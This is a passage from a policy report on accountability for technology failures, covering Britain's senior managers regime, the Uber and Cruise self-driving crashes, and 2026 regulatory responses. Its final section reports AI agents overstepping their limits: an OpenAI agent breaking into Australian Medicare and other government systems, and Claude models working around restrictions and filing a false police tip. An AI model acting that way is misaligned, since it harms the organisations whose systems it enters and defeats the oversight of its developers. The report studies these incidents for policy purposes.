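The British regime grew more clearly out of a disaster. The government rescued several large banks in 2008. Regulators already had to approve people for senior jobs in finance, but they punished very few individuals for the failures. In 2012 it emerged that bankers had been manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and Parliament set up a commission on banking standards. The commission concluded the next year that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament passed a law in December 2013, and the new regime began for banks in March 2016, more than seven years after the rescues. It later spread to most other financial firms.

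A bank may not appoint anyone to certain senior posts until the regulators approve that person for the job. In effect, the manager gets a license for one post at one firm. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. The map is meant to prevent gaps where two managers could each later say a responsibility belonged to the other.

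The "certification" in the regime's name applies to less senior staff who could still do serious harm. Their employer must check and certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. One of these jobs is approving the use of a trading algorithm. The UK therefore covers some of the same people as FINRA, but relies on the employer's judgment and has no common exam.

If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the senior manager responsible for that part of the business for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The 2013 act required managers to prove that they had taken such steps. Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator in an act that became law in May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks. A manager who acted sensibly and was unlucky should escape punishment. This test is close to the standard of care in a negligence case, but a regulator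 enforces it, so nobody has to sue. It is milder than the criminal liability that some people want for the executives of AI companies.

Regulators have opened many more cases than they have finished. On April 27, 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets, had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals under the regime, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Very few cases had ended in a fine. The best-known exception was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written a whistleblowing letter. The small number of penalties could mean that the threat of one keeps managers careful, or that a manager's claim to have taken "reasonable steps" is hard to disprove, but the figures don't show which.

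### The chief information officer of TSB

The case most relevant to software concerns TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB wanted to move from computer systems owned by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform that SABIS, an IT subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent, would design, build and run. SABIS relied on other suppliers. TSB made the main move over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

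The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, already knew who should have made sure that SABIS was ready. The statement of responsibilities for the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the move. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had once run.

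The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) concentrates on a letter of April 5, 2018, in which SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the other suppliers had attached caveats to their own assurances. The PRA found that parts of the letter expressed good intentions rather than facts about completed work. Abarca nevertheless told his colleagues that the bank could rely on the letter, which was not included in the board's papers. He had also not made sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller transfers.

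In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. The PRA and FCA had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, according to the Bank of England. Abarca received no ban. The process took almost five years, slightly longer than it took to revoke the Hyatt Regency engineers' licenses.

The PRA faulted Abarca for accepting a supplier's assurance without checking it properly. It did not portray him as reckless, since he had helped persuade the bank to postpone the move from November 2017. The immediate faults were in the configuration, capacity and coding of the new system, which other people had built. The regulator could make a finding about a named person at TSB without tracing each fault to its author. No public body judged the people behind the 737 MAX software in this way.

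### How the regime applies to AI

UK regulators have applied these rules to AI without creating a separate license for it. The FCA said in 2024 that responsibility for a firm's technology usually belongs to its chief operations officer, while the chief risk officer oversees risk controls. Neither has to be an expert in machine learning. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticized the regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and asked the FCA to explain how much assurance it expected senior managers to have about AI. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reports that an FCA review of AI in retail finance followed in July.

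The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programs. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the guidance as help in applying the existing rules. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

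On November 24 the FCA addressed AI agents, which can act for a customer or an employee with little supervision. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, and for technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy such agents in the sector. The FCA reminded firms that legal obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). If a bank's agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the bank cannot shift its duties to the agent.

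Rundle's complaint matters more for AI than for older technology. A manager has to take reasonable steps, and few people can say with confidence what those are for a new kind of system. The TSB case shows that a reassuring letter from a supplier is not enough. But a bank can test an AI model only for its own purposes. It usually cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not fully understand the model's behavior either. The senior manager at the bank is still responsible for the bank's choice to use the model, while nobody at the AI company has an equivalent personal duty under the regime.

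Some British proposals would apply a version of this approach to AI more widely. A bill that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced in November 2023 would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint a responsible AI officer, but it has not become law. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely and without bias, but would not need a regulator's approval to take the job. The need for approval gives the banking regime much of its force. Turner and Goodman's proposal, which also borrows from financial regulation, would cover the people who develop AI, whereas the senior managers regime mostly covers their bosses.

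For a frontier company, naming managers would be easier than licensing engineers. One executive might be responsible for securing the model's weights, another for testing the model, and a third for deciding whether to release it. Lawmakers would not have to define AI engineering or assume that any one person understood the whole model. An executive who approved a release after reading only a summary of the tests could be in a similar position to Abarca.

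Managers would also have a reason to listen to their staff. An executive who ignored an engineer's written warning that the tests were inadequate would find it hard to argue later that the company had taken reasonable steps. This would give engineers some of the influence Sharma wants them to have, though not a right to refuse an order. But companies might discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

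### Why regulators could reach individuals in finance

Both rules depended on firms already needing permission to operate. A brokerage that wants to deal with the public must generally join FINRA, and a bank needs authorization from the PRA. A regulator that can take away a firm's permission can also tell the firm whom it may employ in important jobs, and the firm has strong reasons to comply. The general software exam had no similar means of enforcement, because a programmer's employer did not need a license to sell software.

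FINRA could also act without a new statute, because an existing law let it test the qualifications of people who work for its members. The SEC relied on that law when it approved the rule. FINRA already had an exam and a register for traders, and it extended both to more people. The British change needed an act of Parliament, but it too built on an older system for approving individuals, and the regulators already had supervisors who knew the banks. Even with these advantages, both changes took years.

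The same arrangement limits whom the rules cover. FINRA cannot examine a programmer at an outside software company. TSB's regulators fined the bank and one of its executives, but the PRA's findings about the suppliers mattered only because TSB had failed to supervise them.

Like the suppliers, most AI companies need no permission to operate. A legislature could still require each developer, without licensing it first, to name an executive who must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company follows its safety framework, and make that executive personally liable to a fine for failing to do so. But the regulator could not then refuse to approve an unsuitable executive, and it would have to acquire the knowledge of each company that financial supervisors already had when they began.

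## Self-driving cars: who was held to account after accidents

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which had no process for judging the safety of such cars. Prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat. California requires companies to get a regulator's permission to run driverless cars. In 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and regulators suspended the company's permits.

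### What the Uber car detected

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it failed to detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. Fortune (2019), citing the investigators' documents,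 reported that Uber had not programmed the software to recognize and react to jaywalkers.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could not avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, leaving that to the safety driver. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was in control. Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

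The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it described her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had made this more likely by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the footage, and its self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management.

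The board also blamed Arizona's transportation department for insufficient oversight. It recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission before testing. Each application would include a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers, and the state would have experts review it. In effect, companies would need a license to test. The board ruled out Vasquez's driver's license and experience as factors in the crash.

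None of the board's recommendations concerned engineers' qualifications, though only two months earlier it had asked dozens of states to require licensed engineers on gas projects. The difference probably reflects what an engineer could check. A seal on a gas plan means that someone competent has compared it with known hazards. Uber's system was experimental and everyone expected it to fail sometimes, so the board focused on how the company prepared for those failures.

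### Why only the safety driver was prosecuted

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign and passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

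Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her mind, because poor management is not usually a crime in itself. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea ended the case without a trial, at which a jury might have heard how much of the danger came from Uber's decisions.

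No Uber engineer appears to have faced a criminal charge or professional discipline. Like the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers who develop self-driving cars generally do not need a state license, so a licensing board had nothing to revoke. No public body decided whether any individual was careless in leaving jaywalkers out of the design or in limiting the emergency braking.

Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were regularly getting into accidents and that many safety drivers were poorly trained, The Information reported that December. Britain's rules for senior bankers would have made such an email risky to ignore, but in Arizona it had no legal consequences for any of the recipients.

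The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The term only partly fits Vasquez. Her main duty was to watch the road, and the charge against her, taken alone, was reasonable. But she had no say in how many people were in the car or what its brakes would do, and the people who decided those things faced no proceedings.

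### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after that kind of collision, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet as it tried to do so. She survived with serious injuries.

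The next day Cruise discussed the accident with several agencies, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Its staff described the first impact but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to rely on a video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

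According to the same investigation, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some engineers, knew about the dragging before the DMV meeting. They had no professional code that required them to tell a regulator about a danger. Such a code might have helped, since it would have applied to many of them at once and required only a short factual statement.

Twenty-two days after the accident, on October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Another state agency suspended the company's permission to carry passengers, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

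The DMV could act quickly because the rules were already in place. California had required companies to get permits to test self-driving cars since 2014, and had later added permits for cars with nobody at the wheel, so the DMV did not need a new law or a criminal conviction to suspend them. Missouri's board took far longer to revoke the Hyatt Regency engineers' licenses, though a permanent revocation needs more proof than a temporary suspension.

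The financial penalties were small. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that let it avoid trial. Prosecutors charged the company but no individuals. Cruise also settled privately with the injured woman, reportedly for at least $8 million.

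Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer. A day later, it laid off about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce, most of whom can't have been involved in the meetings. No regulator had found any of the executives unfit, so they were free to take the same job at another company.

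In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was not the only cause. But Cruise had lost a year in its most important market because of the suspension, while its main rival, Waymo, kept growing. The loss of the business was far larger than the three penalties, which came to about $2.1 million.

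### Laws that make the company responsible

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses who is accountable when a car drives itself, a question that Arizona's prosecutors had to answer under ordinary criminal law. Before a car can legally count as self-driving, the government must authorize it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

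The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person generally commits no offense if it speeds or runs a red light. They still have other duties, such as insuring the car, and they must take over if it signals them to and gives them enough time. If they don't, they are responsible again once that time runs out. For cars that carry passengers with nobody in charge, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act thus has separate approvals for the product and for the firms behind it, much as aviation does.

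A company commits an offense if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it should have provided, and its managers can be guilty too. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Cruise's silence about the dragging is close to what this offense covers, but the heavier penalties would probably not have applied because the woman was injured before the company withheld the information. The managers' liability depends on what the company told the regulator, so an engineer who honestly made a bad design choice would not be committing this offense.

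The government announced the legal review that led to the Act on March 6, 2018, twelve days before Herzberg died, so the Act did not begin as a reaction to either accident. Lawyers working for the official law reform bodies then spent almost four years on the review and held three rounds of public consultation. The Tempe crash gave them a real case to test their ideas against, but they had already set out to decide who should be responsible when nobody is driving. The government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

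Even under this Act, Vasquez might well have been prosecuted. The immunity covers people in cars that the government has authorized as self-driving, but hers was a prototype under test. In British trials the safety driver remains legally responsible for the car.

California's new rules deal with more ordinary offenses. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but let it go because there was no driver to ticket. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, was meant to fix this problem starting in July 2026. Its sponsor, Democratic state assemblyman Phil Ting of San Francisco, called it a direct response to incidents, according to Land Line's *California governor signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* (2024).

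California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The company must also pass the notice to the DMV, but the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe (*California Code, Vehicle Code*, FindLaw). Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes (official summary, CalMatters).

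A notice carries no fine, according to the car site Wheelfront, so it is weaker than the ticket a human would get for the same mistake. But the DMV investigates each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Threatening the permit suits software better than a ticket does, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo and the same fault may be present in thousands of cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) reports that the same rules also opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, so the companies gained something from them too.

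California later added a fine for robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

### Waymo's freeway ban and the Vallejo death

The DMV used its power over permits again in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo said the Highway 101 incident had involved no collisions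 or injuries. Waymo also paused freeway trips in its other markets, which the order did not require.

The DMV acted six days after the construction site incident, before anyone was hurt. It had reason to act quickly, because Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June that might drive into construction zones, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the DMV's action as the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides in a year.

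Federal regulators had similar doubts about another Waymo repair. On November 6 NHTSA began examining whether a software recall in late 2025 had kept the company's cars from driving past stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place. Holding the company responsible gives it a strong reason to fix a fault, but someone still has to judge whether the fix works. At Waymo that person needs no license, and the DMV's order restricts only the company.

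People still carry more of the responsibility in cars they are supposed to supervise. On October 22, 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The car was reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Despite the name, Tesla has sold this system on the condition that owners watch the road and stay ready to take over. California does not require a company to have a driverless permit to sell such a system, so the DMV has no such permit to restrict after a death like this.

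The human driver can face prosecution. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. Tesla itself has mostly faced civil suits. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the company one-third responsible for another death involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in Arizona in which a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian, according to Chen (2026), *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*.

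## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the response of governments

California could take Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways because the company needed a state permit to run them, but companies needed no permit to run AI agents. In 2026 some of these agents began breaking into other organizations' systems. These incidents are the first direct test of whether AI accidents lead governments to license anyone. By early December several governments had announced plans or agreements, nearly all of them aimed at companies. No government or legislature appears to have proposed licensing AI engineers.

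### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and several Australian government systems. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI began reviewing its models' past behavior after its agents attacked several platforms during tests in July. The company has since notified dozens of outside organizations. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

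The breach with the largest political effect took place in Australia early on June 19, local time. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The company used the model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health care system, where it read some non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. It also reached three other government systems, according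 to a Guardian report summarized by the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The known harm was small. Researchers use the Medicare portal mostly to look up aggregate figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had obtained any personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the hack "relatively minor", though both men called it unacceptable.

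Anthropic disclosed similar behavior on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

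### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

Australian ministers complained about the late warning as well as the breach. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by it (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of what it called billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and sent the message to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's senior cybersecurity officials learned of the breach only nine days after the email. Albanese made the breach public on September 24.

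Australia therefore waited 83 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI knew what had happened for at least the last 29 of those days, so a 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in New York's RAISE Act would have brought the email by the middle of August. But a reporting deadline normally starts when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to notice this one. Shortening that part of the delay would require a duty to monitor agents while they act. No duty on AI companies would have removed the nine days after the email, which were the government's own responsibility.

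### What Australia had planned before the breach

Australia was already preparing an AI bill. In July 2026 Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced a set of national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests* and said they expected to put them into law early in 2027. The breach had happened by then, but nobody in the government knew about it, so the plan cannot have been a response to it.

The July plan mostly covered data centers and the use of creative work. Large data centers would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and artists and journalists would keep control over whether companies could train AI on their work. The plan mentioned safety only briefly, as one of several requirements that the standards would make easier to check. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce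 AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The government had also recently created an AI Safety Institute and promised to set out its priorities for consumer safety. A list published by the Attorney-General's Department included workplace safety, automated decisions by federal agencies, and the risks to consumers when AI agents shop on their behalf.

By September 25, the breach had led the government to consider adding mandatory reporting of security breaches by AI companies to the bill, according to *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026), in the same newspaper, treated the incident as support for a campaign that Albanese had already begun.

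The breach does not seem to have sped up the bill. In November the Australian government still planned to introduce it in 2027, as it had in July. But the breach did change the bill's planned contents. A company had told the government too late, and the government now wanted a rule requiring companies to report in time. This is fairly good evidence that the breach caused this part of the Australian plan. The idea was not new, since the EU, California and New York had all written incident reporting into law before anyone knew about the breach.

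Other politicians used the same event to argue for different remedies. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, said the breach and the late notice warranted a halt to new data centers until Australia had proper AI regulation. The Medicare incident had nothing to do with the location of data centers, but data centers were already a subject of political dispute. Kingdon's account of policymaking predicts this behavior.

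### The review and its 18 recommendations

On September 24, the day Albanese disclosed the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* covered five subjects: when companies and agencies should report AI incidents, how the government shares information internally, what AI firms should have to tell the government, whether existing offenses and penalties were adequate, and how to protect government networks. They did not include the qualifications of the people who build or test AI models, so a recommendation to license engineers would have been a surprise.

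The government published 18 recommendations on November 10 and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

Many of the recommendations concern the government's own preparedness. Agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen basic defenses and connect fewer systems to the internet. Officials responsible for national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the dangers those plans cover. The government should also encourage frontier AI companies to do research and safety work in Australia, a goal that gives it some reason not to make the new rules too burdensome.

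Three recommendations bear directly on who is answerable for an AI model:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behavior (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents that agents cause.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting AI developers and others who disclose them. Australia already restricts what the government may do with some of the information that companies give its cybersecurity agencies, and the new protections could work in a similar way.
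- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law.

Recommendations 3 and 4 could conflict. A company that faces large penalties for an incident has a reason to describe it as narrowly as possible. Protecting disclosures would weaken that incentive, but the more the government promises not to use what it learns, the harder it becomes to punish anyone.

### Adopted, planned and merely considered

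Some press reports of November 10 conflated steps that were at different stages. The government had adopted the recommendations as policy and said it had begun work on them, but as EconoTimes pointed out, this created no new legal duty for any company and set no date for a reporting rule.

Albanese also announced plans that went further than the recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that legislation would create an AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties, and would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models.

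The new law might give the companies six duties: to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, identify and manage its serious risks, notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation, publish safety and security frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, says the government would consider these duties, while Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says companies will be required to meet them. The first description is safer because no bill had been published.

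| Measure | Stage in late 2026 | Who would bear the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 recommendations | Accepted as policy on November 10 | Mostly government agencies |
| AI safety regulator with power to penalize | Planned for legislation in 2027 | AI companies |
| Six safety and security duties | Under consideration for the same legislation | AI companies |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Recommended for consideration; Albanese announced a form of it | AI companies |
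| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation | To be considered | Not specified |
| "Failure to prevent" offense | To be considered | AI companies |

None of this would require a company to get a license. A company would have to let someone evaluate its model, but the announcement includes no requirement that the model pass or that the company get permission before releasing it. Much of the list resembles what California and the EU already require.

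Australia went from public disclosure to a plan in 47 days, a typical speed for a government without a permit system. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the US Interior Department took 49 days to tell oil companies that a professional engineer had to certify their wells, but it could already refuse them drilling permits. Australia has no permit system for AI models, and must pass a law before it can refuse an AI company a permit.

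### The "failure to prevent" offense

Under recommendation 8 of the review, officials will consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that behaves harmfully if the company did not take "reasonable steps" to stop that behavior. Australia has a similar offense for companies that fail to prevent bribery of foreign officials.

The purpose is to get around a difficulty with existing law. It is a crime in Australia to gain unauthorized access to restricted data, but prosecutors generally have to prove what the accused knew or intended. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company or person who deployed the agent knew or intended, which is very hard when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister,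 wanted to rule out a defense that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

A failure-to-prevent offense would let prosecutors focus on what the company did beforehand, but Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, told Dynamic Business that it would still be difficult to work out whether a harm was foreseeable and who was at fault. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expected civil penalties to be much more useful. He compared the idea to workplace safety law, where an employer who acts unreasonably pays a civil penalty and one who recklessly disregards safety can face criminal charges.

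British regulators also apply a "reasonable steps" test to senior bankers, and there, as here, the test leaves open what those steps are. The incidents have begun to make this clearer. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That may be too simple for an agent whose task was to do research online. But Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, and a prosecutor could cite that as evidence that another company in the field thought the precaution practical.

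The offense probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the conduct has to be harmful and the government itself described the effects as minor. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach, although Albanese had said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences".

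As drafted, the recommendation would make the company criminally liable. Walsh went further. In September he said that Australia ought to prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable, and in November he called for the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. He argued that fines had not worked because the companies were so rich that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". The argument has some force, because an executive cannot treat prison as a business cost, the way a company can treat a fine. But Walsh did not call for the engineers who set up the agent's task to be liable or to hold any qualification.

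The other criminal option in recommendation 8, penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", does not specify who would face them. Parliament could write that offense to cover executives who knowingly ignored the new regulator. Walsh's proposal is therefore still possible, though the government has not endorsed it.

OpenAI apologized on September 29 for its handling of the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again in October to a parliamentary committee on AI and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon was the first named person who had to answer publicly for what the agent did, and he held no license that could be revoked.

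### The White House Accord and the American states

On September 29, the day OpenAI apologized, President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

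The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts in December may have little to check a company against except its own policies. Someone also has to decide who is competent to audit a frontier developer, a question Illinois raised with its audit law.

The duties apply to companies, which will have to staff safety teams. But as the White House has described the two commitments, neither requires team members to hold a license or gives them power to stop a release. The Accord also has no legal penalty for a company that drops out, though the administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June suggests that a refusal could still hurt a company.

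It is hard to say how much the incidents contributed. The signing came five days after Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, which seems too little time to negotiate the agreement from scratch. But OpenAI's agents had attacked other platforms two months earlier, which could have made the companies more willing to sign. The ideas were older than the incidents. Dean Ball had proposed in 2025 that private bodies with government authorization check AI developers, and Trump's order of June 2026 had already set up voluntary cooperation on testing. Policy was already moving toward some form of this agreement, and the incidents most likely helped to speed it up or strengthen it.

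Policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York also made a joint call on AI policy. All three states have laws that put duties on AI developers. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before the agents' break-ins, so those incidents cannot have caused the two laws. The incidents may have strengthened the three states' case, but only for the kind of rule those states had already chosen, which holds companies rather than their engineers accountable to the state.

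### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to reach a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

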